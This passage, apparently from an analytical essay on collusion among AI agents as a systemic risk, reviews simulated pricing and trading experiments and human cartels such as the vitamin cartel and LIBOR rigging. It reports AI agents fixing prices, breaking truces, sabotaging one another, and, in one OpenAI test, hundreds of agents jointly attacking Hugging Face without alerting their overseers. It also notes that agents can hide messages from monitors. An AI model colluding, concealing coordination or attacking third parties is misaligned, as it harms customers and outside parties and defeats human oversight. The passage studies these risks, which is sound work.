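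OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality out of ten. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These figures probably overstate the collusion. o3 was one of the thirteen contestants, and it graded what agents wrote, not whether prices rose. Some high scores went to a seller and a buyer who had agreed on a price. In one case, scored 9, a Claude seller asked 40, the buyer bid 64 and they traded at 52. That is ordinary bargaining unless it cheats the other bidders. The instructions also told each agent that it was only an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which may have encouraged it to leave legal questions to someone else.

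Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler pricing game with three to eight agents, all paying the same wholesale price and each seeking its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once and had agreed on price floors by round 3. One agent opened by saying that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". No one had told the agents to collude, and tacit collusion among eight sellers should have been hard to sustain.

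Anthropic also removed the direct channels and reports that the agents still colluded, using a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. This result is harder to interpret because sellers of identical goods also match prices when they compete, as the two sellers in the pricing game do when both charge 10. The price level would show whether the agents colluded, but Anthropic does not give it. Removing a channel may not stop explicit collusion, since agents can sometimes hide messages from whoever monitors them.

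Agreements between agents do not always last. In July 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had three models run competing vending machines in a simulation. All of them bought drinks at $1.50, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5, also in the simulation, broke 11 truces across all the runs. Proposing a cartel is evidently easier than maintaining one, and customers are harmed only if the cartel holds.

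### More sellers and different models

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* is the most direct test of whether collusion survives small, realistic changes to a market. Its agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and could not communicate. The instructions set the period over which an agent should maximise profit, which made it patient or short-sighted.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
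|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

With five sellers, collusion had not emerged by the end of the experiment. With three, prices took longer to settle than with two but ended further above the competitive level. This may partly reflect the wider gap between competitive and monopoly prices when there are more sellers. In Lee's market, a monopolist's price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four, so a larger group has more to gain if it can sustain collusion. Even so, a regulator could not assume that adding a third seller prevents collusion.

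Differences between agents mostly weakened collusion, as theory would predict. A short-sighted agent has little to fear from a future price war, and an agent that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably tell when to start one. But when the models differed in size, the larger one led and the smaller one followed, and their prices ended up almost as far above the competitive level as those of two models of the same size.

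Using models from different developers does not reliably prevent collusion either. On average, Lee found no significant difference between mixed markets and markets where all four sellers used the same model. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together captured 92% of the possible gain, more than four Gemini or four Claude sellers did. Four sellers using models from four different developers captured only 2%, and half of those runs ended near the competitive price. Lee's explanation is that Gemini starts with high prices and stops cutting them early, which raises the price at which a market settles unless enough rivals start lower or keep changing their prices. The evidence for any single combination is weak, because none of the seven mixing effects remained statistically significant after Lee's main correction for multiple comparisons. Lee also describes a 2026 experiment on dividing markets,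 in which pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as identical pairs.

Collusion persists when the market becomes a little more realistic, but its strength changes a great deal, and not always in the expected direction. This is a problem for the argument about systemic risk, because collusion that depends on the number of sellers, the data each can see and a sentence in the prompt should appear in some markets and not in others, even where many deployers use the same model.

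### Whether developers can train it away

Andon Labs' simulations are also the best available evidence on what developers can do. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They can email one another and are threatened with shutdown if they underperform, according to *Andon Labs*, an online profile of the company. Futurism reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel there.

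In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson says that Anthropic traced the cartels, along with lies and threats to rivals, to training in business tasks and training in resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, Anderson writes, the behaviour disappeared. If that were right, one developer could have ended the collusion for everyone who used its model. The fourth premise, that no single developer, deployer or user can prevent the harm, would then be wrong for this kind of collusion.

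But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less than earlier versions had. In separate simulations described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 formed price-fixing cartels in 4 of 12 runs. Opus 4.8 probably differed from its predecessor in other ways too, so the improvement may not have come from the missing training.

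The improvement did not last. Fable 5, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. With so few runs, the gap could be luck, since a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. However, the Arena results also suggest that Fable 5 is more prone to collusion. In five runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 had more chances to collude because it sent about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, but a larger share of its emails were also about coordination.

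GPT-5.5 refused to collude and still finished ahead of Fable 5, so refusing did not keep it from doing well in business. But its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed the $2.15 floor a few weeks later. In both developers' models, a tendency to collude appeared or returned within one or two releases. A developer that wants to prevent this would have to test every new version in a market with several agents, because collusion can't show up when a model is tested alone.

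Making agents better behaved may also make them less effective commercially. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but was worse at running the business. The training that Anthropic removed had a legitimate purpose, because deployers do not want agents that dishonest suppliers can easily cheat. A developer selling agents for commerce will be tempted to restore similar training.

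Asking a model whether it will collude is no substitute for testing it. In 2024, ChatGPT would have assured a merchant that using it would not lead to collusion with other sellers, as a screenshot from Fish and colleagues shows, yet GPT-4 agents kept prices high in their experiment. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs speculates from one evaluation that the model is deterred more by how easily misconduct can be detected than by the harm it does, because it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers pushed it to.

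Deployers can instruct agents not to collude, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion, but in the 2026 experiment on dividing markets, forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it.

### From simulated markets to real ones

The most striking of these results are the cartels that agents form by messaging each other, but in present markets competing sellers' agents interact mostly through prices. The experiments without messages are therefore the better guide to those markets. Collusion in those experiments is less reliable and harder to distinguish from habit.

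The experiments have few sellers and steady demand, but this limits them less than it first appears. Some real markets are just two petrol stations on the same road, and the German data come from such places. Fish and colleagues also found that high prices persisted when they repeated their experiment with random changes in demand, with unequal products and with a much newer model, GPT-5.2. The more important limitations are that no new seller can enter, suppliers' prices do not change, and no customer leaves for good after feeling cheated. A new seller would be a particular threat to sellers that hardly respond to being undercut.

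Real sellers would also face a mixture of other software, and Bichler and colleagues give examples of how much the outcome can depend on the opponent. One opponent followed a crude rule, raising its price a step after each sale and lowering it a step after each round without one. The language model matched its price exactly from round 3, and both reached the maximum price by round 21. Another opponent, which used the rival's visible price to work out what it could have earned, stayed a step or two below the language model's price and took 71% of the profit. The model gave up its high price after about 200 rounds. The first result is somewhat worrying because the crude rule resembles a cheap repricing tool more than a laboratory algorithm.

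The instructions are the least realistic part. A firm wants profit, but it can also cap prices, tell its agent to obey competition law, or have an employee approve each price change. The Arena's threat of shutdown is far from normal business practice. Some models also notice that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real, and an agent that believes this may fix prices more readily than it would in a real shop.

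The experiments show that AI agents, including newer models from several developers, can collude without instruction, but not how often agents in commercial use do so. Keppo and colleagues explain that language models have not been setting prices long enough to produce much public data, although Delta and Virgin Atlantic already use generative AI tools for pricing. The petrol study suggests that investigators could find out by comparing fares, before and after adoption, on routes where every airline uses such a tool and routes where only one does. If fares rose only where every airline used one, investigators would still need the tools' instructions and records to know whether anyone had told the tools to hold prices.

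## How local collusion could become system-wide harm

Two colluding petrol stations overcharge only the drivers who buy from them. For collusion among AI agents to be a systemic risk, it would have to arise in many places at once and impair something that outsiders depend on (the second and third premises of the argument). This might happen by three routes. Sellers in many markets could use the same model and start colluding for the same reason. Agents could draw other agents into misconduct. Or agents could collude in a financial market, where other people would trade in response to the distorted prices. Researchers have observed some steps of these routes in working systems and simulated others, but the last step of each is still conjecture.

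### One model in many markets

Anthropic had 30 agents, all running on the same model, start building a computer game together at the same moment. Eighteen named their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) "mvp-game-loop". Other agents wrote short stories with no guidance on the subject, and several of them, across several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, told to create something impressive, over half the agents built one of two kinds of program. They hit similar failures even though they could have warned one another.

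Such conformity can make tacit collusion easier because it helps sellers settle on a price. In the two-seller game, patient sellers can sustain any price between 10 and 20, and the theory doesn't determine which. Suppose one opens at 20 and the other at 18. The first loses all its customers, treats the lower price as an undercut and starts a price war, although the second was only guessing. Two copies of one model are more likely to open at the same price and avoid this price war. In Lee's markets, every Claude seller opened at 2.50.

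Conformity helps most when there are few sellers. If 18 of 30 agents make the same choice, the chance that two agents picked at random both made it is

(18/30) × (17/29) ≈ 35%.

The chance is 11% for four agents and below 1% for eight. This limits only the sellers' first move, because they can still converge later by adjusting their prices.

Some evidence from simulated markets suggests that similar agents collude more easily. Keppo and colleagues found that most differences between agents weakened collusion, but Lee found no clear advantage for sellers that all ran on the same model.

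Because copies of a model behave alike, they can also all turn on each other. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does. The agents could talk and all settled on the same strategy, but then they all betrayed one another at the same time. In another experiment, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. Each quickly assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work.

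Similarity also makes agents fail at the same time, because a joint failure of a hundred agents is so improbable only when they fail independently. Anthropic tested this by asking agents to get jobs through a system that could handle only a limited number. Each agent could improve its chances by asking more often, so the agents wrote small programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

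This was correlated behaviour, not collusion, since no agent held back for another and none benefited. It is still the clearest example in these experiments of what the third premise requires, because a service that every agent needed almost stopped working. Collusion in the ordinary sense, such as an agreement to ask once a minute, would probably have let more jobs go through.

Anthropic suggests something similar, a central forum where agents can agree on good practice. But when its pricing agents had a private channel, they used it to agree on price floors. A forum that prevents congestion could also make price-fixing easier, unless someone outside the group monitors what the agents agree to.

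How many markets could one model affect? In a July 2026 opinion, the French competition authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the AI agent market, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*. Suppose the three split this equally, with 28% each, and that sellers in 10,000 separate markets choose a provider independently. Ignoring smaller providers, the number of markets in which every seller has the same provider would be:

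| Sellers per market | All use one particular provider | All use the same provider, whichever it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 784 | 2,352 |
| 3 | 220 | 659 |
| 4 | 61 | 184 |
| 8 | fewer than 1 | about 1 |

An update that made one provider's model more likely to collude with its own copies could then start collusion in nearly 800 two-seller markets at once, but in only about 60 four-seller markets. These numbers would be higher if competitors tend to choose the same provider. They would also be higher if the updated model colludes with other models, since at least one seller would be using it in 48% of the two-seller markets.

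However, the 84% figure is a poor guide to the agents that set prices. The market covered by the French opinion consists mostly of agents that write text, produce images or write code. Agents that complete purchases were not yet available in France. Companies that contributed to the opinion did raise the risk of algorithmic collusion, which the Autorité de la concurrence says could occur if agents began taking part in price negotiations. The figure may also understate dependence on a few models, because smaller firms can build their agents on other companies' models.

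Anthropic expects agents in real deployments to vary more than those in these experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude, but it still expects them to act more alike than people would. There is good evidence that copies of a model behave alike and that a few firms supply most agents, and simulations suggest that similarity can help sellers collude. But nobody has observed a model update start collusion across many commercial markets. Even if an update did, the harm might be limited to higher prices, unless the colluding agents supplied something like reserve power for a grid.

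### Agents that influence one another

Agents with different models could still collude if misconduct spreads between them. An incident in July 2026 shows how many agents can become involved. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very difficult cybersecurity test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that about 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and none of the 1,200 alerted OpenAI.

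This was an internal test, not a commercial deployment. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring and was using models with weaker safeguards against hacking. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research investigated for six days and covered only a small part of the episode. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and Axios reports that these agents sometimes missed evidence or got things wrong.

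The agents colluded by the definition used here, because they cooperated to do better on their test at the expense of Hugging Face and against the wishes of OpenAI, which had meant them to work alone. The collusion was explicit, and no pricing experiment has approached its scale. It is less certain whether the collusion spread, because the number of participants doesn't show how they came to take part.

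A small calculation shows why. Suppose each agent that joins an attack persuades R others on average. If R is below 1, each agent that starts on its own leads to a total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

participants. An R of 0.5 gives two participants per starter, and an R of 0.9 gives ten. Seven hundred participants could therefore come from 350 independent starters or from 70. If R is 1 or more, a single starter could be enough, and the attack would grow until it ran out of agents to persuade. The first case is mostly a common cause, many copies of a model responding alike to the same impossible task. Only the last would be a chain reaction.

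The records do contain signs that agents influenced each other. Some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it, and used techniques that other agents had shared. But Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the others unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 agents that found the others were at most about 6% of those in the test, and they may have been unusually easy to persuade, so we can't conclude from the 700 that joined that more than half of ordinary agents would follow their peers into an attack. An experimenter could measure the influence directly by giving the same task to agents that cannot communicate and counting how many attack anyway.

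Training may have made the agents more open to influence. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that subagent training played an important part. This training teaches agents to take assignments from another agent that directs the work, and developers have strong reasons to do more of it because it lets groups of agents take on larger tasks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents running on another developer's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had also coordinated across test runs, though Anderson considers that incident less serious.

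More controlled tests show agents often give way to a group. Anthropic put agents in groups of four and had them choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. With most models, groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, but with Mythos 5 they did so about 85% of the time. An agent whose owner had told it not to fix prices might likewise drop its objection once the other agents seemed to agree, although nobody in this experiment stood to gain from collusion. The Mythos 5 result suggests that such deference may decline as models improve.

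Anderson cites further evidence against a strong chain reaction, a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues which found that developers can currently limit the spread of bad ideas between agents easily. But he also cites work by Weckbecker and colleagues on influence through associations too subtle for a reader to notice, which would be much harder to filter out. Agents could also fail together without influencing one another if something in a place they all visit, such as a popular website or a market's public price list, triggered the same misconduct in each.

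Groups of agents can damage a shared resource even when misconduct doesn't spread among them, as happened with the overloaded job queue. An agent that serves only one user has reason to take more than its share, while a single agent serving everyone would have reason to consider the harm to all of them. But using a single agent would not solve the problem in a market, because an agent that sets prices for every seller is in effect a monopolist. Relying on a single agent would also bring back the risk that one flaw affects everyone.

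The idea that collusion could spread from one firm's agents to another's, and from market to market, remains conjecture. An agent that colludes in one market would have to collude in another, or persuade agents there to do so. For example, a retailer's agent that sells both shoes and furniture might offer furniture sellers the deal it already has with shoe sellers. The OpenAI incident is a weak precedent because one company ran all the agents and could have ended the attack by shutting them down. Rival firms' agents have no common operator, but they also have less contact with each other. Outside shared codebases, they interact mostly through prices and bids.

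### Traders that learn to hold back

In a financial market, agents can affect people who never deal with them, because everyone who holds an asset sees the same price. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied how that price behaves when learning programs trade on private information. Their market has four kinds of participant. Speculators know exactly what an asset will be worth at the end of the round. Noise traders buy and sell at random. A third group, which could represent small investors, ignores news and buys when the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sets the price and takes the other side of any remaining orders. It sees only the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, so it cannot tell informed orders from random ones.

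The more the speculators buy, the more they push up the price they pay. On average the price is

price = long-run average + λ × (total units the speculators buy),

where λ is the amount by which one unit moves the price. Take an asset with a long-run average of 100 that will be worth 112 today, and let λ be 1. If two speculators buy x and y units, the first earns

(112 − 100 − x − y) × x = (12 − x − y) × x.

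Its best order is (12 − y)/2, where y is its rival's purchase. If both follow this rule, each buys 4 units and earns 16. If they acted as a cartel, each would buy only 3, the price would rise less, and each would earn 18.

| | Units bought by each | Price | Profit of each | Distance from true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4 | 108 | 16 | 4 |
| Three-quarters of the way to cartel profit | 3.5 | 107 | 17.5 | 5 |
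| Full cartel | 3 | 106 | 18 | 6 |
| One speculator cheats on the cartel | 4.5 and 3 | 107.5 | 20.25 and 13.5 | 4.5 |

Traders therefore collude by trading less on what they know. As in the pricing game, each is tempted to cheat, but the threat of aggressive trading later can deter them.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs like those economists had used to study pricing. The programs could see the previous round's price and asset value and the current asset value, but they could not communicate. In the main experiments with two speculators and little random trading, the programs captured about 75% of the gap between competitive and cartel profits. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, which matches the second row of the table.

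The programs traded cautiously because they had learned to punish aggressive trading. When the experimenters forced one program to trade more aggressively for one round, it earned more at the other's expense. In the next round, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual, then gradually returned to cautious trading. The programs did not respond to small price movements. When they could no longer see the last price, the extra profit vanished. Similarly, hiding rivals' prices lowered prices in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues.

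High profits appeared for a different reason when random orders were roughly as large as the speculators' own. Like the pricing programs that Abada and Lambin studied, the trading programs rarely repeat an action that lost money, such as a large order placed when random buyers pushed up the price. After a lucky round, a program keeps placing large orders until ordinary results correct its estimate. Only bad luck has a lasting effect, so the programs become too cautious, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". In this market, a program did not respond when its rival traded aggressively.

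Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling either result collusion, because the study rules out agreement, communication and intent. That is a fair point about everyday usage and perhaps the law. Under the definition used here, only the programs in the quiet market collude, because each holds back because of what the other would do. The programs in the noisy market hold back only because of a learning error, but investors should want a remedy for that too.

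The two mechanisms also respond differently to competition. As the number of speculators rose from four to nine, the share of the possible gain they captured fell in the quiet market, as expected, but rose in the noisy one. More careful learning weakened the noisy-market effect, but traders may not adopt it. When Dou and colleagues let the programs choose their own learning rate, the programs could all settle on crude learning, even though one program could have earned more if it alone had switched to more careful learning.

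Whichever mechanism is at work, the price carries less information. In the worked example, it stops at 107 instead of 108, although the asset is worth 112. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness as the ratio of the variance of the speculators' orders to the variance of random orders. Cutting the speculators' combined order from 8 units to 7 lowers this ratio by about 23%, since (7/8)² ≈ 0.77. The market also becomes less liquid, so an order of a given size moves the price more.

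Most of the money is still an ordinary transfer between traders. In the quiet market, each speculator earned about 54 in the simulation's units, and investors who ignored news lost about 108. The speculators would have earned most of this under competition too, because they knew more. The harm could become systemic through those outside the market who rely on the price, such as a bank that accepts shares as security for a loan or a company that uses its share price to decide whether to build a factory. The simulation includes no such banks or companies, so it shows that the price gets worse but not that anything else stops working.

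Real traders might never reach this outcome in the same way, because the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one trade per second on a US exchange, even 20 million rounds would take more than three years, though a firm could train its program in a simulation first. All the speculators in the main experiments also used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues describe as "instrumental, though not necessary" for collusion. A shared design could therefore also matter for agents without language models.

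Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, defends the simulations by arguing that a learning program, unlike a human volunteer, does not know whether it is in a laboratory. This removes one doubt about experiments, but probably not the main one, which is that a program may behave differently in a real market with other rivals and other rules. Reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning, is already in use, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type based on it. But Goldstein concedes that there are no available data on which traders use which algorithms, so nobody can yet repeat the German petrol study for shares.

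### Speculators and trend-followers

Later work by the same economists suggests that AI traders could learn to create a bubble, which can do much more damage when it collapses than a price that is slightly too low. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with a few informed speculators and many positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. The market also has arbitrageurs, who bet against prices they think are wrong but face limits that keep them from correcting every error.

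The speculators can profit from the trend-followers by buying heavily together when good news arrives, which pushes the price above what the asset is worth. Trend-followers see the rise and buy, pushing the price higher still. The speculators then sell to them, and the price falls back in what Goldstein describes as a "crash-like reversal". The same scheme works in reverse, with bad news and a price that falls too far.

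Suppose each price rise leads trend-followers to add a further rise b times as large. If the speculators first push the price up by 4, the total rise is

4 × (1 + b + b² + …) = 4 / (1 − b),

which is the same sum that describes how an attack might spread among agents. With b at 0.5 the price rises by 8, and with b at 0.9 it rises by 40. Once b reaches 1, only arbitrageurs or a shortage of buyers can stop the rise. This simple version leaves out much of what happens in the study, but it shows why a moderate increase in trend-following can make a market far less stable.

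This scheme is harder to sustain than collusion on a high price. The temptation to cheat is the same in every round of the pricing game, but a speculator's temptation grows with the bubble. If two speculators plan to sell tomorrow at the peak, either could do better by selling today and leaving the other to sell into a falling market. The threat of punishment is also weak, because if no large bubble forms, the others have little to take away from a cheat. One would therefore expect people to need explicit communication to manage the scheme.

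Simple Q-learning programs did not find the scheme, but Goldstein reports that programs with an added planning ability did, without communicating. These programs could anticipate how their trades today would change the prices they faced later. According to Dou, they learned a more complicated version of the price triggers in the earlier study. When trend-following was strong, they settled on creating bubbles and then exploiting them, and prices became much more fragile.

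The Bank of England's financial policy committee has similarly warned that AI traders might learn that volatility is profitable and act to cause it, in a report described in Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*. The committee was speculating about real markets. The simulations make its warning more plausible by showing that suitable programs can learn this in a market built for the purpose, but they don't confirm it.

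Speculators can amplify a trend without AI or collusion. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) recounts earlier work by De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, which showed that rational speculators may do so when other investors chase rising prices. The 2026 study derives a similar result for learning agents on an automated exchange. The AI-planning programs add coordination, since they enter and leave together without an agreement. Whether the harm results from collusion depends on how much worse this coordination makes a bubble than independent speculation would. If rival speculators would create nearly the same bubble on their own, preventing collusion would do little to protect the market.

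Dou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen, Peng and Zhou, which suggests that AI-driven trading strategies earn most of their profits from small investors who trade on patterns in past prices. The study is evidence that real markets contain traders these strategies can exploit, but not that the strategies collude against them.

AI agents could also chase trends themselves. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) used a language model to classify the written reasoning of language-model traders in experimental markets. During bubbles, the traders often described an asset as overvalued but bought it anyway, planning to sell in time, and they chased rising prices. If many households let such agents invest their savings, trend-following could become stronger and more uniform, and the planning programs did most damage under those conditions. This is conjecture based on two separate simulations, since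 no study here puts both kinds of agent in one market.

Results for Q-learning may not apply to language models. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared both as investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Early withdrawals can leave losses for those who stay, so each investor has to guess what the others will do. Q-learning investors coordinated well, but when the fund's assets might default, they withdrew too much and made the fund more fragile. Language-model investors held differing beliefs, so they coordinated less well and were harder to predict. This is in tension with Anthropic's finding that copies of one model act alike, and it suggests that models that act alike when naming a branch may still hold different beliefs about a market.

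A run on a fund comes closer to the financial definition of systemic risk than a bubble does, because a fund under pressure may stop paying investors who need their money. But the investors in the fund-run experiment were not colluding. A bubble mostly moves wealth from trend-followers to speculators, which falls outside the definition unless it disrupts a financial service. That disruption could occur if banks had lent against the inflated asset, or if market makers stopped trading during the reversal, as many did in the flash crash of 2010. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* calculates a threshold at which market-making collapses in its model, but the speculators in the AI-planning study do not trade in that market. No simulation yet covers the whole sequence, from traders that learn to collude, through a bubble and its reversal, to a bank that stops lending.

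## Coordinated failure in finance, electricity and software

Failures in markets and infrastructure run by people have gone further than any simulation of AI agents, and investigators have documented several in detail. This section covers six that differ in whether anyone colluded and whether any system broke down: a vitamin cartel, the rigging of the LIBOR interest rate, California's electricity crisis, the losses of quantitative funds in August 2007, the 2010 flash crash and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. In each case it matters whether the parties cooperated or only acted alike, what made the harm spread or stay contained, who could have stopped it alone, and whether the rules that followed worked.

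### A cartel that broke nothing

From 1989 to 1999 the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche, Germany's BASF and several other producers ran cartels in about a dozen vitamins. They agreed on prices and sales quotas, and met regularly to check that everyone kept to them. In 1999 Roche agreed to pay a US criminal fine of $500 million, and BASF agreed to pay $225 million. In 2001 the European Commission fined eight companies a total of €855 million.

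Makers of food and animal feed overpaid the vitamin cartel for years, but they could still buy vitamins. Vitamins keep for months and make up a small part of the cost of feed, and no other market based its prices on vitamin prices. New producers could also enter the market. Chinese companies undercut the vitamin C cartel, which ended in 1995, and by the Commission's figures European revenue from vitamin C fell from €250 million to €120 million within three years.

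Any large producer could have ended its cartel by cutting prices, just as either seller can in the two-seller game. The French company Rhône-Poulenc eventually confessed to the US authorities in exchange for immunity. The US had strengthened its leniency policy in 1993, and in 2002 the EU made immunity more certain for the first company to come forward. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that US discoveries of cartels rose just after the 1993 change and later fell below their old level. Leniency would produce this pattern if it exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones, though the later fall may also reflect cartels becoming better at hiding.

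### A benchmark that banks could bend

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, affected the interest many people paid, though few outside finance thought about it. Each morning a panel of large banks estimated the rates at which they could borrow from other banks, and the average helped determine payments on loans, mortgages and derivatives. About $400 trillion of contracts once referred to it, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The end of LIBOR* (2024). EURIBOR did the same job for the euro.

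The banks that supplied the estimates for LIBOR also held contracts whose value depended on it. Deutsche Bank calculated that in September 2008 it could gain or lose up to €68 million for each basis point (0.01 percentage points) that LIBOR moved. *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement* (Gandhi, Golez and colleagues, 2018) cites this figure to show why even tiny distortions were profitable.

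*Final Notice* (2012), issued to Barclays by Britain's then Financial Services Authority (FSA), describes how the bank skewed its submissions between 2005 and 2008 to benefit its own derivatives traders and sometimes traders at other banks. Barclays also tried to influence what other banks submitted. The CFTC (2012), the US derivatives regulator, quotes emails in which Barclays' submitters answered requests with phrases such as "always happy to help". The European Commission treated such cooperation as cartels and imposed fines of €1.71 billion (The Global Treasurer, *European Commission Fines Banks €1.71bn for Participating in Cartels*, 2013).

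This explicit collusion was only part of the misconduct. During the financial crisis, newspapers read a high submission as a sign that a bank was in trouble, so managers at Barclays told staff to submit lower numbers. Barclays believed that other banks were already submitting numbers that were too low. This "lowballing", as the FSA calls it, needed no cooperation, because a bank had the same motive whether or not it talked to its rivals.

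A bank could also profit from a rival's false submission without asking for it. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that the five most heavily penalised banks gained $15.39 billion from manipulation between 2001 and 2010, of which $4.15 billion came from their own manipulation. The rest came from manipulation by other banks, which often wanted LIBOR to move the same way because they held similar contracts.

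The averaging method offered some protection. Until 2011 the panel for dollar LIBOR had 16 banks. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight. Suppose the 16 honest submissions run from 4.01% to 4.16% in steps of 0.01 percentage points, which gives a published rate of 4.085%. Then some of the banks with the lowest submissions submit 5.00% instead.

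| Banks that submit 5.00% | Published rate | Rise in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.085% | 0 |
| 1 | 4.095% | 1 |
| 4 | 4.125% | 4 |
| 5 | 4.239% | 15.4 |

The calculation discards up to four false submissions, so the rate can't rise beyond what the honest submissions allow. A fifth false submission enters the average, and the higher it is, the more the rate rises. The panel was therefore much more vulnerable to a group of liars than to a single one. The FSA likewise concluded that the risk of manipulation increased materially when Barclays acted with other banks. But even one basis point was worth a lot to a bank like Deutsche, so a trader had a reason to try with fewer than four accomplices.

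The distortion in LIBOR affected every contract that referred to it, including contracts between parties who had never dealt with the panel banks. It is less clear whether this made the rigging systemic. A benchmark that no longer measures borrowing costs has stopped working properly, even if it is still published on time each morning. But one side's loss on a contract was usually the other side's gain, and the FSA described a risk to confidence and stability rather than an actual disruption.

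One honest bank could not have corrected the rate alone, because the other banks' submissions would still have entered the average. Barclays could at least have stopped its own part in the manipulation. Its compliance department heard concerns about the bank's submissions three times in 2007 and 2008 and failed to deal with them, and the bank had no specific controls on submissions until December 2009. Barclays later exposed the euro cartel and so avoided a fine from the Commission, according to the law firm CMS. The bankers' association that ran LIBOR could do little more than report inaccuracies.

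Regulators first investigated and imposed penalties of nearly $9 billion, and later introduced new rules. In 2013 another company took over LIBOR, and banks had to name a person accountable for submissions and keep records. Authorities then moved markets to rates based on actual overnight transactions, and the last version of LIBOR ended on 30 September 2024.

Because the penalties came before the new rules, Gandhi and colleagues could separate the effects of the two. Through 2010, banks' submissions tended to move in the direction that would have profited them. The pattern then disappeared, both at banks that regulators had punished and at those they had not. They had to infer each bank's interests from its share price, a noisy measure, but the timing suggests that the threat of punishment reduced manipulation before anyone redesigned the benchmark.

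There is less independent evidence for the redesign. The Financial Stability Board's *Progress report on LIBOR and other benchmarks transition issues* (2022) found that the move away from LIBOR had improved stability and integrity, but the FSB had coordinated that reform itself. Manipulation was also only one of the reasons to replace LIBOR. The FCA, the FSA's successor, also cites the lack of active markets underlying the rate, which meant that even honest banks had to guess.

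Prosecutors had less success against individual traders. Britain's Serious Fraud Office won nine convictions, while juries acquitted 11 people, according to ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). By 9 October 2026, the courts had quashed eight of the nine convictions. The last conviction they quashed was that of Christian Bittar, who had pleaded guilty, according to Harris-Davison's *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (2026).

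In *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), which led to the later appeals, the UK Supreme Court reasoned that a submission was an opinion and was false only if the submitter did not hold it. The trial judge had in effect decided for the jury whether the submissions were false in this sense. The courts did not find that the rates had been honest, however, and there was still "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Tom Hayes.

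### California's missing power

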